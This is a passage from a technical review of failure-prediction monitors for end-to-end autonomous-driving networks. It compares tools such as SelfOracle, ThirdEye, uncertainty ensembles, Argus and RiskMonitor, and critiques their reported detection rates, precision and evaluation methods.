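Even in this favourable test, many unusual images were harmless, and SelfOracle was probably signalling an alarm for about half of the normal driving in altered conditions. Its developers explain that the weather was often too mild to cause a misbehaviour. All the altered laps took place on the three tracks that SelfOracle had learned, whereas a real road would add other harmless novelties, such as new buildings. In *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2022) worked on retraining the predictor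 as conditions change.

*DeepGuard* used the same approach, simulator and three driving networks as SelfOracle and reported better figures. Its best version predicted 93% of misbehaviours with Chauffeur, 83% with DAVE-2 and 80% with Epoch, compared with 81%, 76% and 76% for SelfOracle's best autoencoder. But *DeepGuard* defines a false alarm as a warning in normal conditions, such as sunshine, and a miss as a failure to warn in abnormal ones. An alarm in light rain therefore doesn't count as false, even if the car would have driven on without trouble. The 93% may therefore partly measure how well the tool recognises bad weather.

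DeepGuard also acts on its alarms. When the reconstruction error reaches 0.05, it waits briefly to see whether the error falls before warning the driver. From 0.059 it also slows the car, and from 0.069 it brakes to a stop and hands over control. DeepGuard reportedly prevented 89% of the misbehaviours it predicted. Checking such a figure requires running each case again without the intervention, because a car that stops after a needless alarm looks just like one that has avoided a crash.

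### What the whole-image error overlooks

The reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, so it is far more sensitive to the weather than to a small object on the road. The fitted curve from before has a mean of 0.038 and a 5% threshold of 0.056. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pedestrian fills 1% of the image, and the autoencoder gets those pixels wrong by half the brightness range, their squared error is 0.25 instead of the usual 0.038. The score then rises by 0.01 × 0.212, or about 0.002, which is a fifth of a standard deviation and would be lost in the normal variation.

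Suppose instead that the whole scene is 0.14 darker, on the same scale, than the autoencoder can reproduce. This adds 0.14², or about 0.02, to the score and takes it past the threshold. The driving network may handle the darker road without difficulty, while the pedestrian may matter a great deal.

The autoencoder also has no information about the driving network beyond having been trained on similar images. If the driving network has learned to handle a kind of scene badly, the autoencoder can still rate the image as ordinary. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) created such cases with deliberately damaged versions of DAVE-2. The damage imitated common development mistakes, such as mislabelled training data or a badly chosen learning rate. The cars drove in sunshine on a familiar track, and the researchers kept only networks that didn't fail from the start.

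In one example, the car drives straight on at a right-hand bend. The view becomes unusual only after the car has left the road, and SelfOracle's score stays below the threshold until then, so the alarm comes too late to be of much use.

### Reading the network's attention

An attention map, also called a saliency map, marks the pixels that most influence a network's output. If the network normally relies on lane markings but now relies on trees, it may be about to steer badly, even in a familiar scene.

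Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) tried this on recorded driving in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 images from one front camera, then trained a second network of the same design to predict the size of PilotNet's steering error from its attention map. The second network learned from recorded errors, unlike SelfOracle, which learns only from normal driving. Because a well-trained model makes few errors to learn from, they deliberately used a weakly trained version of PilotNet to produce the maps.

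They counted a steering error of more than 5 degrees as a failure and compared the attention maps with ordinary camera images as input.

| Steering-wheel angle | Failures caught from attention maps | Failures caught from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps help most when the wheel is nearly straight and don't help in sharp turns. Like Hecker and colleagues' network, this PilotNet had no route information and did poorly at junctions and in sharp turns. Either input could therefore reveal many of those failures just by showing a turn.

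The study gives no false-alarm rate, so the gain at small angles might come from raising more alarms. The method also predicts the error on the current image, so it gives no warning time. Mohseni and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suggest that they improve on those of Hecker and colleagues. But their "safety gain" is the share of failures caught, whereas Hecker and colleagues' is the improvement over handing control to a person at regular intervals.

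ThirdEye goes back to learning from normal driving alone. For each image, it calculates how much the steering output f would change if each pixel changed slightly, which is the gradient ∂f/∂x. Gradients can jump sharply between nearly identical images, so ThirdEye uses a method called SmoothGrad, which makes 20 copies of the image with random noise added and averages their maps:

h(x) = ( 1 / 20 ) × Σ ∂f/∂x, evaluated at x + noise

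Stocco and colleagues tried three ways to turn the map into a score:

- the average value of the map
- the average change since the previous map
- the error when an autoencoder trained on normal maps tries to rebuild this one

ThirdEye sets its threshold as SelfOracle does, by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from normal driving. It then uses either the average or the highest score in each second. The highest worked much better. With the change score, it caught 99% of failures, compared with 67% for the average, and had slightly better precision. Averaging smooths out single odd frames, as SelfOracle does, and here that seems to have removed useful evidence.

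It is not entirely clear why the scores work. Stocco and colleagues expect attention to become weaker and more scattered before a failure, which should lower the map's average, but the tool raises its alarm when the average is high. The printed formula for the change score also lets increases and decreases cancel, so the score would be zero if attention moved from the lane markings to the trees and the total stayed the same.

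A gradient also isn't quite the same as attention. If the steering output were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the same for every image, however bad the steering. Real networks are more complicated, but a network can still rely on the right pixels and produce the wrong steering output.

### ThirdEye against SelfOracle

Stocco and colleagues compared the two tools on 349 failures of DAVE-2. About two-thirds of the failures came from the damaged networks. The rest came from SelfOracle's original weather and darkness conditions, or from milder conditions with rain, snow or fog but no change in the sky. For each failure, the tools had to raise an alarm within a one-second window placed 1, 2 or 3 seconds before it.

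In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) repeated the comparison on 265 failures from the same sets of simulations, as a baseline for methods that measure the driving network's own uncertainty. They found that the earlier work had treated 15 frames as one second in every simulation, although different machines had recorded them at different frame rates, so they used each simulation's actual frame rate. The table gives averages over the three warning times.

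| Conditions | Tool | Caught, 2022 | Precision, 2022 | Caught, 2024 | Precision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weather and darkness | ThirdEye | 100% | 30% | 94% | 19% |
| Strong weather and darkness | SelfOracle | 87% | 23% | 95% | 72% |
| Milder weather | ThirdEye | 96% | 34% | 75% | 12% |
| Milder weather | SelfOracle | 98% | 23% | 84% | 44% |
| Damaged networks in sunshine | ThirdEye | 100% | 69% | 95% | 43% |
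| Damaged networks in sunshine | SelfOracle | 74% | 48% | 57% | 65% |

In 2022, ThirdEye's advantage in catching failures was clearest with the damaged networks, as expected for a tool that looks inside the driving network. In the re-test, ThirdEye kept that advantage but lost the one it had in bad weather.

Both studies rank the tools by the F3 score, which combines precision P with the share of failures caught R and gives much more weight to R:

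F3 = 10PR / ( 9P + R )

In 2022, Stocco and colleagues reported scores of 85% for ThirdEye and 57% for SelfOracle, a relative improvement of 49%. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues found the reverse, with SelfOracle at 75% and ThirdEye at 66%. Some of this reversal comes from the thresholds. The 2022 study set both tools' thresholds for 5% false alarms, while the 2024 study used the threshold that worked best for each tool on its test simulations, which was 5% for ThirdEye and 1% for SelfOracle. The stricter threshold helps to explain SelfOracle's higher precision. Choosing thresholds on the test data probably inflated both tools' scores.

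The 2022 gap between ThirdEye and SelfOracle was also doubtful from the start. In strong weather and darkness, SelfOracle's precision of 23% and catch rate of 87% give an F3 of about 68%, but the paper reports 33%. The paper averages its scores over several weather conditions, so some mismatch is possible, but precision would have had to vary enormously between conditions to produce a difference this large. If the F3 were 68%, SelfOracle's overall score would be about 69%, and ThirdEye's improvement would be about 24%.

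The re-test also shows how quickly SelfOracle's warning fades when the weather doesn't do most of the work. These are the shares of failures it caught at each warning time:

| Conditions | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weather and darkness | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Milder weather | 98% | 91% | 62% |
| Damaged networks in sunshine | 82% | 49% | 41% |

When a damaged network is driving, the car may already be at the edge of the lane one second before it leaves the road, so the camera image is starting to look unfamiliar. Three seconds before, the image often still looks normal. In the original experiment, by contrast, SelfOracle performed almost as well when it had to warn six seconds ahead. ThirdEye caught 99% of the damaged networks' failures one second ahead and 91% three seconds ahead.

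However, the tests with damaged networks have a serious weakness. Both studies define false alarms as alarms during sunny laps driven by the undamaged network, although both also describe their precision figures as measured in abnormal conditions. If the figures follow that definition, a score that was always high for a damaged network and always low for the undamaged one would catch every failure with no false alarms, even though it could not predict when the car would leave the road.

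ThirdEye's score may not show when a damaged network is about to fail. Its results barely changed between one and three seconds before a failure, which Stocco and colleagues attribute to the damaged networks being fairly uncertain all the time. But in their example of the missed bend, the score rises sharply only a few seconds before the car goes straight on, so at least in that case it carried information about timing. Counting alarms while the damaged networks drive uneventfully would show how typical that case is.

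ThirdEye would also need to run faster. Calculating 20 gradients for every image is slow, and Grewal and colleagues found it 105 times slower than their ensembles of driving networks. If they mean the smallest ensemble, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image, ThirdEye needs about a quarter of a second. It would then finish only about four images a second, while the simulator produced ten or more. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds per image on the same computer. They ran everything on an ordinary processor, and a graphics chip would be quicker.

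## Does a driving network's own uncertainty rise before it errs?

SelfOracle scores the camera image, and ThirdEye scores the parts of the image that influence the steering. The network's uncertainty about its output would be a more direct signal, but a standard steering network doesn't provide it. It outputs a single angle for each image, even for a dirt track when it was trained only on motorways. Some networks choose from a list of angles and give each a probability, but Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, warn that these probabilities can be high even for images far from the training data. Researchers therefore collect several outputs for the same image and measure how much they differ.

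### Two ways to get several answers

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally stop using it after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on while the car drives and run each image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random set of units and gives a slightly different steering angle.

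A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. They usually have the same design and training data but start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders.

Either method produces N steering angles for one image, y₁ to y_N. The car steers by their mean μ, and the uncertainty score is their variance σ²:

μ = ( 1 / N ) × Σ yᵢ

σ² = ( 1 / N ) × Σ ( yᵢ − μ )²

Suppose five networks give steering angles of 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5 degrees. The mean is 2.0 and the variance is 0.12. When a parked car appears ahead, the networks give −8, −7, −7, 8 and 9 degrees, and the variance rises to 60. The mean is −1 degree, which steers almost straight at the parked car, although each network alone would have steered around it. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) uses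 a similar obstacle to explain why a car needs more than the average answer.

Uncertainty can come from scarce training data (epistemic) or from the scene itself (aleatoric). Kuhn gives the example of a bicycle on a car's roof, which may confuse a network that has only seen the two separately. This uncertainty is epistemic because training on more such images would solve the problem. Raindrops on the lens cause aleatoric uncertainty because they hide information that no amount of training can restore.

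The variance of the steering angles mainly measures epistemic uncertainty. Where data are scarce, training doesn't force the networks to predict similar angles. But if the scene is ambiguous, they may all learn to predict a similar average. If half the recorded drivers went left at a fork and half went right, networks trained to minimise squared error will tend to steer down the middle, and the variance will be low.

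Networks that output probabilities allow a finer measure, called mutual information. It uses entropy, H, which is zero when one angle has all the probability and highest when every angle is equally likely:

I = H( average probabilities ) − average of H( probabilities in each pass )

Suppose there are only two angles, left and right. If every pass gives each a probability of 50%, both terms are 0.69 and I is zero, because the scene is ambiguous but the passes all give the same prediction. If half the passes give left a probability of 100% and the other half give right 100%, the first term is still 0.69 but the second is zero, so I is 0.69. A high value therefore points to gaps in what the network has learned. Kuhn notes that a failure predictor needs to detect both kinds of uncertainty, because either can lead to a crash.

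### First tests in simulators

In their 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues drove two versions of PilotNet around the Udacity simulator's track at about 15 mph. One version output a single steering angle, and the other chose from 200 narrow ranges of angle. Each image went through the network 128 times, and a desktop computer did this fast enough to keep up with the simulator's six images a second.

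They first labelled 200 images by hand, calling a steering angle unsafe if driving in that direction for about three seconds would take the car off the road. Variance identified the unsafe angles with an AUROC of 0.64, and mutual information did so with 0.77. The two scores came from different networks, so the choice of score may not explain the whole gap.

Mutual information predicted crashes best three seconds ahead, catching 73% of them with a false-alarm rate of 28%. In the five crashes the paper lists individually, the clearest peak came between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before impact. The score first crossed a threshold earlier, between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. These early crossings are weak evidence that the score gives early warning, because at six readings a second and a false-alarm rate near 28%, about a dozen readings would cross the threshold in any 7.5 seconds of normal driving.

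The 2019 study used the CARLA simulator instead, and the car responded to its network's uncertainty as it drove. The network repeatedly sampled steering angles, and its confidence score was the share of samples close to the chosen angle. The car slowed and alerted the operator when the score fell below 70%, and braked and handed over control when it fell below 60%. It also slowed when mutual information was high.

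In the main test, the car approached a stationary vehicle 40 metres away, in conditions unlike its training. The stopping rule raised its estimated chance of staying safe from 0% to 90%. In familiar conditions, the car stayed safe and never asked for help, which is more telling because a rule that always stopped the car would also have helped in the main test. The researchers chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty behaved in earlier runs, and they don't report how many seconds of warning the rule gave. The network used variational inference, which learns a range for each weight, rather than dropout.

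The "statistical guarantees" in the title concern how many samples or simulated runs are enough. To estimate a probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of being further out, researchers need

n > ln( 2 / γ ) / ( 2θ² )

Estimating safety to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 simulated runs. The guarantee applies only to the simulated conditions, and it would hold even if the uncertainty score did not predict errors. On a simulated roundabout, the dropout network drove perfectly in its training weather, but its overall safety estimate was 87% across other weather without rain and 58% when rain was included.

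### Grewal, Tonella and Stocco's comparison

Grewal and colleagues tested both methods on the same 265 simulated failures they used to re-test SelfOracle and ThirdEye. They trained versions of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 sunny images and kept only those that could drive several laps without trouble. For dropout, they switched off 5% to 35% of units and ran 2 to 128 passes per image. The ensembles had 2 to 120 members. They scored each second of driving by its highest variance and used the same alarm windows as in the re-test.

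The table gives the share of failures caught, followed by precision, averaged over strong weather and darkness, milder weather, and damaged networks in sunshine.

| Method | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% / 39% | 95% / 38% | 83% / 34% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 81% | 97% / 81% | 84% / 71% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 81% | 98% / 81% | 88% / 77% |
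| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 84% / 89% |
| SelfOracle | 94% / 67% | 79% / 60% | 64% / 53% |
| ThirdEye | 93% / 25% | 89% / 25% | 82% / 24% |

The ensembles did best overall, with F3 scores of 90% to 94%. Dropout reached 76% at most, about level with SelfOracle, and scored slightly lower with 128 passes than with 32. One likely reason for the gap is that all the dropout passes use parts of the same trained network, while ensemble members can learn quite different solutions.

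Small ensembles were also the fastest, because the computer ran the members in parallel. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of fifty took 17.7, while dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128.

In milder weather, the detection rate drops fastest as the warning time grows. The ensemble of 10 caught every failure one second ahead but only 79% three seconds ahead, and the ensembles of 5 and 50 fell to 70%. In strong weather and darkness, all three ensembles caught every failure at all three warning times. As with SelfOracle, they may partly have been detecting the weather.

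The paper's abstract says that ensembles detect most misbehaviours "without any false alarms". This is true of the 50-member ensemble when it predicts one and two seconds ahead, but in strong weather and darkness the ensembles of 5 and 10 had a precision of only about 42%. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. Grewal and colleagues counted them only in sunny driving, with one simulation for each of the three sets of failures, and apparently used the same simulations to set the thresholds. If each simulation was a single lap, together they lasted less than half an hour. Even if the thresholds had been set on separate simulations, half an hour without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour. The table also shows only the configurations that scored best on the test failures.

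The study also may not have measured the uncertainty of the networks that failed. The failures came from recordings made for the ThirdEye study, in which other networks were driving. Grewal and colleagues retrained DAVE-2 for dropout and the ensembles, and they appear to have run these new networks on the recorded images. If so, the scores for the damaged networks show that undamaged networks' predictions disagree on images from a badly steered car. That is useful for a monitor, but it is closer to Fridman and colleagues' second steering network than to a measure of the driving network's own uncertainty, which might have been low in the damaged networks.

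### When the whole ensemble is wrong

An ensemble can agree on a bad answer. If y is the right steering angle, the members' average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average of ( yᵢ − y )² = ( μ − y )² + σ²

The first part is the error that the members share, and the second is the variance. If the road required 12 degrees, the five networks that steered between 1.5 and 2.5 degrees would have an average squared error of 100.12, and the variance would account for only 0.12 of it. The car would leave the road with an uncertainty score as low as on an ordinary straight.

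Ensemble members are most likely to share an error when the training data leads them all to it. If the recorded drivers usually kept their speed when the car was already moving fast, every member may learn to rely on speed and ignore a red light. Wrong labels can likewise teach every member the same error. Members can also agree wrongly when a scene looks familiar except for one small detail that matters, such as a temporary sign. Giving members different random starting weights does little to prevent any of these errors.

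More diverse training can turn some shared errors into visible disagreement. Grewal and colleagues list several ways to do this, although they used only random starting weights and shuffled data themselves:

- In **bootstrapping**, each member trains on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement.
- Members can have different numbers of layers or different activation functions.
- Members can use different training settings, such as learning rates.

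A bootstrap sample the same size as the original dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples. In a five-member ensemble, a situation that appears in only one recording therefore has about a nine in ten chance of being in some members' training data but not others', which can make their predictions for it differ. But resampling can't add a situation that no recording contains, and if every recording has the same bias, all the members will still learn it. Each member also learns from fewer distinct examples, which may make it drive worse.

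Different designs help only partly, since the two networks in Fridman and colleagues' image-classification test still shared many of their mistakes.

Evidence from real roads is less encouraging than the Udacity results. On BMW's test-fleet data, the uncertainty of Kuhn's five steering networks predicted disengagements only weakly. This may be partly because the networks can be confident when they are wrong, and partly because steering angles alone can't reveal some failures.

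### Uncertainty in current planners

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Monte Carlo dropout to UniAD, an end-to-end planner that outputs a path, on recorded city driving. They measured uncertainty by how widely the endpoints of the sampled paths spread. This measure identified plans that came within a metre of another road user with an AUROC of 0.64, the same as variance achieved for unsafe steering angles in 2018. Its average precision was 11.6%, compared with about 8% for guessing. A five-member ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.815, but it used conflicts between each member's plan and other road users, not variance.

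The spread of the sampled paths' endpoints may be the wrong thing to measure. It is large if the paths differ only in how fast the car pulls away on an empty road, even though that difference is harmless, and small if they all pass too close to a cyclist.

Dropout gave better results in a simulated policy that receives the positions of road users directly, without a camera. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 113,000 simulated drives by an uncertainty score. The score combined mutual information about the next action with the variation in the policy's estimates of how well the drive would go. The share of drives that ended in a collision, a road departure or a failure to finish was 1.0% in the least uncertain tenth and 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth.

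This is clear evidence that uncertainty can track failure, but an alarm based on it would be imprecise. About 3.6% of drives failed, so flagging the most uncertain tenth would catch roughly 40% of the failures, but 85% of the flagged drives would be fine. The study also ranks whole drives, so it doesn't show how early a warning would come. During training, half the simulated vehicles earned rewards for making their neighbours more uncertain, so an ordinary policy's uncertainty may behave differently. Without this reward, adding dropout lowered the share of drives that reached their goal without a collision from 99.3% to 98.5%.

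A related score measures how much a planner's plan changes from one moment to the next, and takes less compute because it needs no extra passes. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a score predicted collisions, traffic-rule violations and route deviations within 2 seconds for three planners in CARLA. Its AUROC was 0.715 for DriveTransformer, 0.751 for UniAD and 0.810 for VAD. They didn't compare it with dropout or an ensemble, which would take a lot of compute with models this large. Their timing figures imply that UniAD takes nearly a second per step on a data-centre graphics chip, so running five copies one after another would take almost five seconds.

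Some planners keep several possibilities open by design, which provides an uncertainty score without extra copies. *DriveMind* (2026) gives each of its interpretations of the scene a weight w and computes the entropy of the weights:

U = −Σ w × ln( w )

The entropy score U is 0.69 when two interpretations have equal weight and 0.20 when their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. It measures how evenly the weights are spread, not how likely an error is. The score is high when there are two equally good ways round a parked van, and low when the planner puts nearly all its weight on one wrong interpretation. *DriveMind* illustrates the score with example scenes, which can't show how often high entropy precedes a mistake.

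An uncertainty score that tracks errors in familiar driving conditions may not give reliable probabilities in unfamiliar ones. Guan and colleagues warn that uncertainty from ensembles and from multiple candidate paths can be poorly calibrated when conditions change. *SUPER-AD* (2025) calls miscalibration a fundamental limitation of end-to-end planning and tries to reduce it by feeding uncertainty about the perceived scene into the planner.

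The choice of error measure also matters, because distance from a human driver's path can be misleading. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports results for a planner called VaVAM driving in a closed-loop simulator. Its plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in drives that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 metres in completed drives. An uncertainty score that perfectly predicted this distance would therefore have tended to rate the completed drives as riskier.

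## Can a collision be forecast from what the planner plans and computes?

Most current end-to-end planners output a path for the next few seconds, and many also predict where other road users will go. A monitor can compare the path with these predictions to check whether the car and another road user will be in the same place at the same time. An uncertainty score can't show this.

### Do the paths overlap?

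The simplest check draws a box around each road user, moves the boxes along their expected paths, and finds when, if ever, the car's box first touches another. Timing matters because two paths can cross safely if one vehicle has passed before the other arrives.

The other road users' paths are predictions, and their errors grow quickly. If the monitor predicts an oncoming car will keep its speed but the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the predicted position is 1 metre off after one second and 9 metres off after three. The monitor may then warn of a collision that won't happen. If the oncoming car speeds up instead, the monitor may miss a real one. Larger boxes allow for such errors but cause more false alarms.

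A monitor that reuses the planner's own predictions also works least well when a wrong prediction has caused the planner to miss a danger. UniAD, for instance, adjusts its path to avoid the space it predicts other road users will occupy, so checking that path against the same predictions will rarely reveal an overlap.

The monitor in *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes its own predictions from a bird's-eye map of the scene, which a separate perception network builds from the camera images. It calculates each vehicle's movement over the next 3 seconds from that vehicle's current acceleration and steering, and assumes that pedestrians keep walking straight ahead. It enlarges the predicted boxes over time, up to 130% of the real size for the car itself and 200% for other vehicles.

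Let C(t) be the clock time of the earliest overlap that Argus predicts at frame t. Argus flags a danger when

C(t) ≤ C(t − 1)

Argus flags a frame if it predicts a collision at the same clock time as the previous frame did, or earlier, because nothing is then resolving the conflict. For example, if one frame predicts a collision at 12.50 seconds, Argus flags the next frame if it predicts 12.50 or earlier, but not if it predicts 12.60. When four of the last five frames are flagged, a simpler controller takes over from the planner. It steers around obstacles and adjusts its speed as if following another car. The planner regains control after 20 frames without a flag. Argus also takes over when the car is about to ignore a stop signal or has stalled.

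On 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, Argus reduced the average collision rate of three planners from 9.9 to 4.8 per kilometre. Over these and 20 longer routes, it caught 94.2% of violations with a precision of 63.9%. A takeover counts as correct if it comes within 3 seconds before a violation, even if it leaves too little time to brake. The precision also depends on how often the planners crash, which is about once every 100 metres without Argus. With a policy that rarely fails, nearly all the takeovers would be needless.

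Wang and colleagues also tested Argus with the exact positions of everything in the simulator, which removes perception errors. Precision rose only to 69.1%, and there were still 4.1 collisions per kilometre. Most of the needless takeovers therefore seem to come from mispredicting where road users will go, and only a few from misjudging where they are.

Waiting for several flags removes some of these false alarms. The table shows a smaller test of UniAD on ten routes. The last column estimates the number of needless takeovers by assuming the test had only six violations, which fits all the reported rates.

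| Flags needed | Violations caught | Precision | Implied needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 30% | 14 |
| 2 of 3 | 100% | 40% | 9 |
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 50% | 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 100% | 67% | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 57% | 3 |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 60% | 2 |

Requiring four flags out of five looks best here, but one or two different events could change the ranking. Waiting would also take longer on the road than in the simulator, where four frames last only 0.2 seconds. On the test computer, the monitor took about 365 milliseconds per frame, mostly to build the bird's-eye map. Four frames would therefore take about 1.5 seconds, half of Argus's 3-second look-ahead.

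Path crossings can also show where a planner came close to failing. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) searched crash-free CARLA traffic simulations for road users that crossed the car's path nearby, or would have come too close if the car's speed or turning had been slightly different. They then re-ran those moments with small changes, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. This exposed 38% more failures than choosing moments with SelfOracle, which looks for unfamiliar images, and 129% more than choosing them at random. However, the search relies on finished simulations, which include what the other road users did next, so the result is little evidence of how early a warning would come on the road.

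### Prediction errors that matter to the plan

Many wrong predictions do no harm. If a car two lanes away slows unexpectedly, the plan may still be safe. In separate work on task-relevant failure detection, Farid and colleagues therefore judged prediction errors by their effect on the plan's cost, a number that rises as the situation becomes more dangerous for the car.

Their monitor calculates the plan's cost in each of the predicted futures and compares these costs with the plan's cost given what the other road users actually do. If it raises an alarm when the actual cost is higher than in 95% of the predicted futures, and the predictor's probabilities are right, the alarm will go off only about 5% of the time. Engineers can therefore set the false-alarm rate without collecting any failures. In the experiments, this monitor had the highest AUROC of those compared. But it can react only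 after another road user departs from the prediction, so it detects a problem that has already begun.

### Learning the collision loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad a network's output is during training. Planners often have several, including a collision loss that penalises paths too close to other road users. Planners calculate it in different ways, but a simple version is

collision loss = Σ max( 0, 1 − d(t) )

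where d(t) is the distance in metres from the planned position to the nearest road user at time t. A path that passes others at 3, 0.6 and 0.8 metres has a loss of 0 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6. A path that always stays at least a metre away has a loss of zero. In training, the recording contains everyone's later positions. On the road, those positions are still in the future, so the car can't calculate the loss.

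RiskMonitor, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, estimates whether the collision loss will be positive. It is a small network attached to a trained planner whose weights stay frozen, so adding the monitor doesn't change how the car drives. Its inputs are the latent features that the planner uses to predict other road users' movements and those it uses to plan the car's path.

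These features may contain information that the finished paths leave out. For example, a planner might predict that a cyclist will ride straight on while its features still contain signs that the cyclist could turn. A plain overlap check assumes the planner's predictions are correct, but RiskMonitor also learns from what happened in the recordings, so it can pick up on the kinds of scene where those predictions tend to be wrong.

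One version of RiskMonitor takes only internal features as input. Another also receives the geometry of the paths, so it doesn't have to infer from the features how close the paths come. The geometry should help most when the predictions are good and the plan clearly passes too close to someone. When the predictions are wrong, the geometry is wrong too, and the monitor has to rely on any warning signs in the features.

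Xiong and colleagues tested RiskMonitor on four planners. On nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, it caught half of the collisions with a precision of 46.5% to 63.1%, depending on the planner. On NeuroNCAP, which turns recorded drives into realistic closed-loop simulations of near-collisions, it again caught half of the collisions, with a precision of 95.0%.

RiskMonitor's precision is probably higher on NeuroNCAP in large part because half of the samples there are positive. Catching half of those positives at 95% precision means raising false alarms on 2.6% of the negative samples. In Xiong and colleagues' dropout test on UniAD, about 8% of plans in recorded driving were positive. With that share and the same recall and false-alarm rate, RiskMonitor's precision would be about 62%, within the range it reached on nuScenes.

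Most of the "collisions" on nuScenes are probably close passes, because the dropout test counted any plan that came within a metre of another road user. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) found that two other planners' paths led to a collision within 3 seconds in only 1.3% and 1.6% of nuScenes samples. Some of those would not be real crashes either. For example, if the planned path is slower than the human's driving, the recorded car behind can run into it because recorded cars don't react.

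### The braking test

Xiong and colleagues also let RiskMonitor's alarms trigger braking, which cut UniAD's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 63.9% to 23.7%, a reduction of about 63%. This closed-loop result is better evidence that the warnings came early enough to be useful than a precision figure would be.

The collision rate doesn't measure the downsides of needless braking. NeuroNCAP's scenarios put another vehicle in the car's way, so braking is often the right response even if the monitor can't distinguish good plans from bad ones. In Seyam and colleagues' experiments, training a planner on scripted dangers to always brake as hard as possible lowered its NeuroNCAP collision rate from 37.5% to 33.1%. Training it on a calculated escape path for each scene lowered the rate only slightly more, to 30.8%. They explain that with one threatening vehicle and no cross traffic, stopping usually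 avoids the crash. A fair test of RiskMonitor would compare it with a rule that brakes equally often at random moments, and would also measure delay and the risk of being hit from behind.

The nuScenes results give a rough idea of how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. If 8% of samples are positive and the monitor checks twice a second, its precision implies about 170 to 330 false alarms an hour. Many would occur in consecutive checks, so several alarms would make the car brake only once. The car would still brake far too often for passengers and following drivers, unless engineers chose a stricter threshold and accepted more misses.

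### Most planners had detected the vehicle they hit

An analysis by Seyam and colleagues helps show where a monitor should look for failures. They ran the unmodified planner DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP and checked whether it had detected the other vehicle before each crash. They counted the vehicle as detected if it appeared in the planner's own detections at least half the time it was between 5 and 35 metres away. By this measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and a second planner, SparseDrive, had done so in 95.8%.

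The table gives the share of DiffusionDrive's simulated encounters with each result.

| Other vehicle | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Head-on | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

A monitor that warned only when the planner had missed the vehicle would have caught about 4% of these crashes. Its alarms would also have been wrong more often than if it had warned in every encounter, because the car crashed in 17% of the encounters where the planner missed the vehicle, compared with 30% of those where the planner detected it. This is probably because most of the missed vehicles were stationary, and the car rarely hit stationary vehicles.

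The result doesn't depend much on how strictly "detected" is defined. Raising the required share of detections from 30% to 70% lowered the figure for DiffusionDrive from 97.8% to 89.3%. Seyam and colleagues found further evidence by retraining only the planning layers on a mix of ordinary driving and 50 generated dangerous scenes for each planner. Collision rates fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive, although perception stayed the same.

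Some of what Seyam and colleagues call planning failures may be errors in predicting movement, the same kind of error that limits an overlap check. A planner can detect a car and still misjudge its speed or wrongly predict that it will give way. The scenarios also involve a single vehicle in the automated car's way. Perception may fail more often with a half-hidden pedestrian or an unusual object on the road.

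A monitor therefore has to evaluate how the planner plans to respond to a detected vehicle, at least for crashes with vehicles in plain view. Checking the quality of the camera image or the confidence of the object detector isn't enough.

### Checking the scene and the plan together

*REDOUBT*, a framework that Wang, Zhou and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, combines a check of the plan with a check for unfamiliar scenes. They argue that each check misses failures that the other can catch. REDOUBT treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain.

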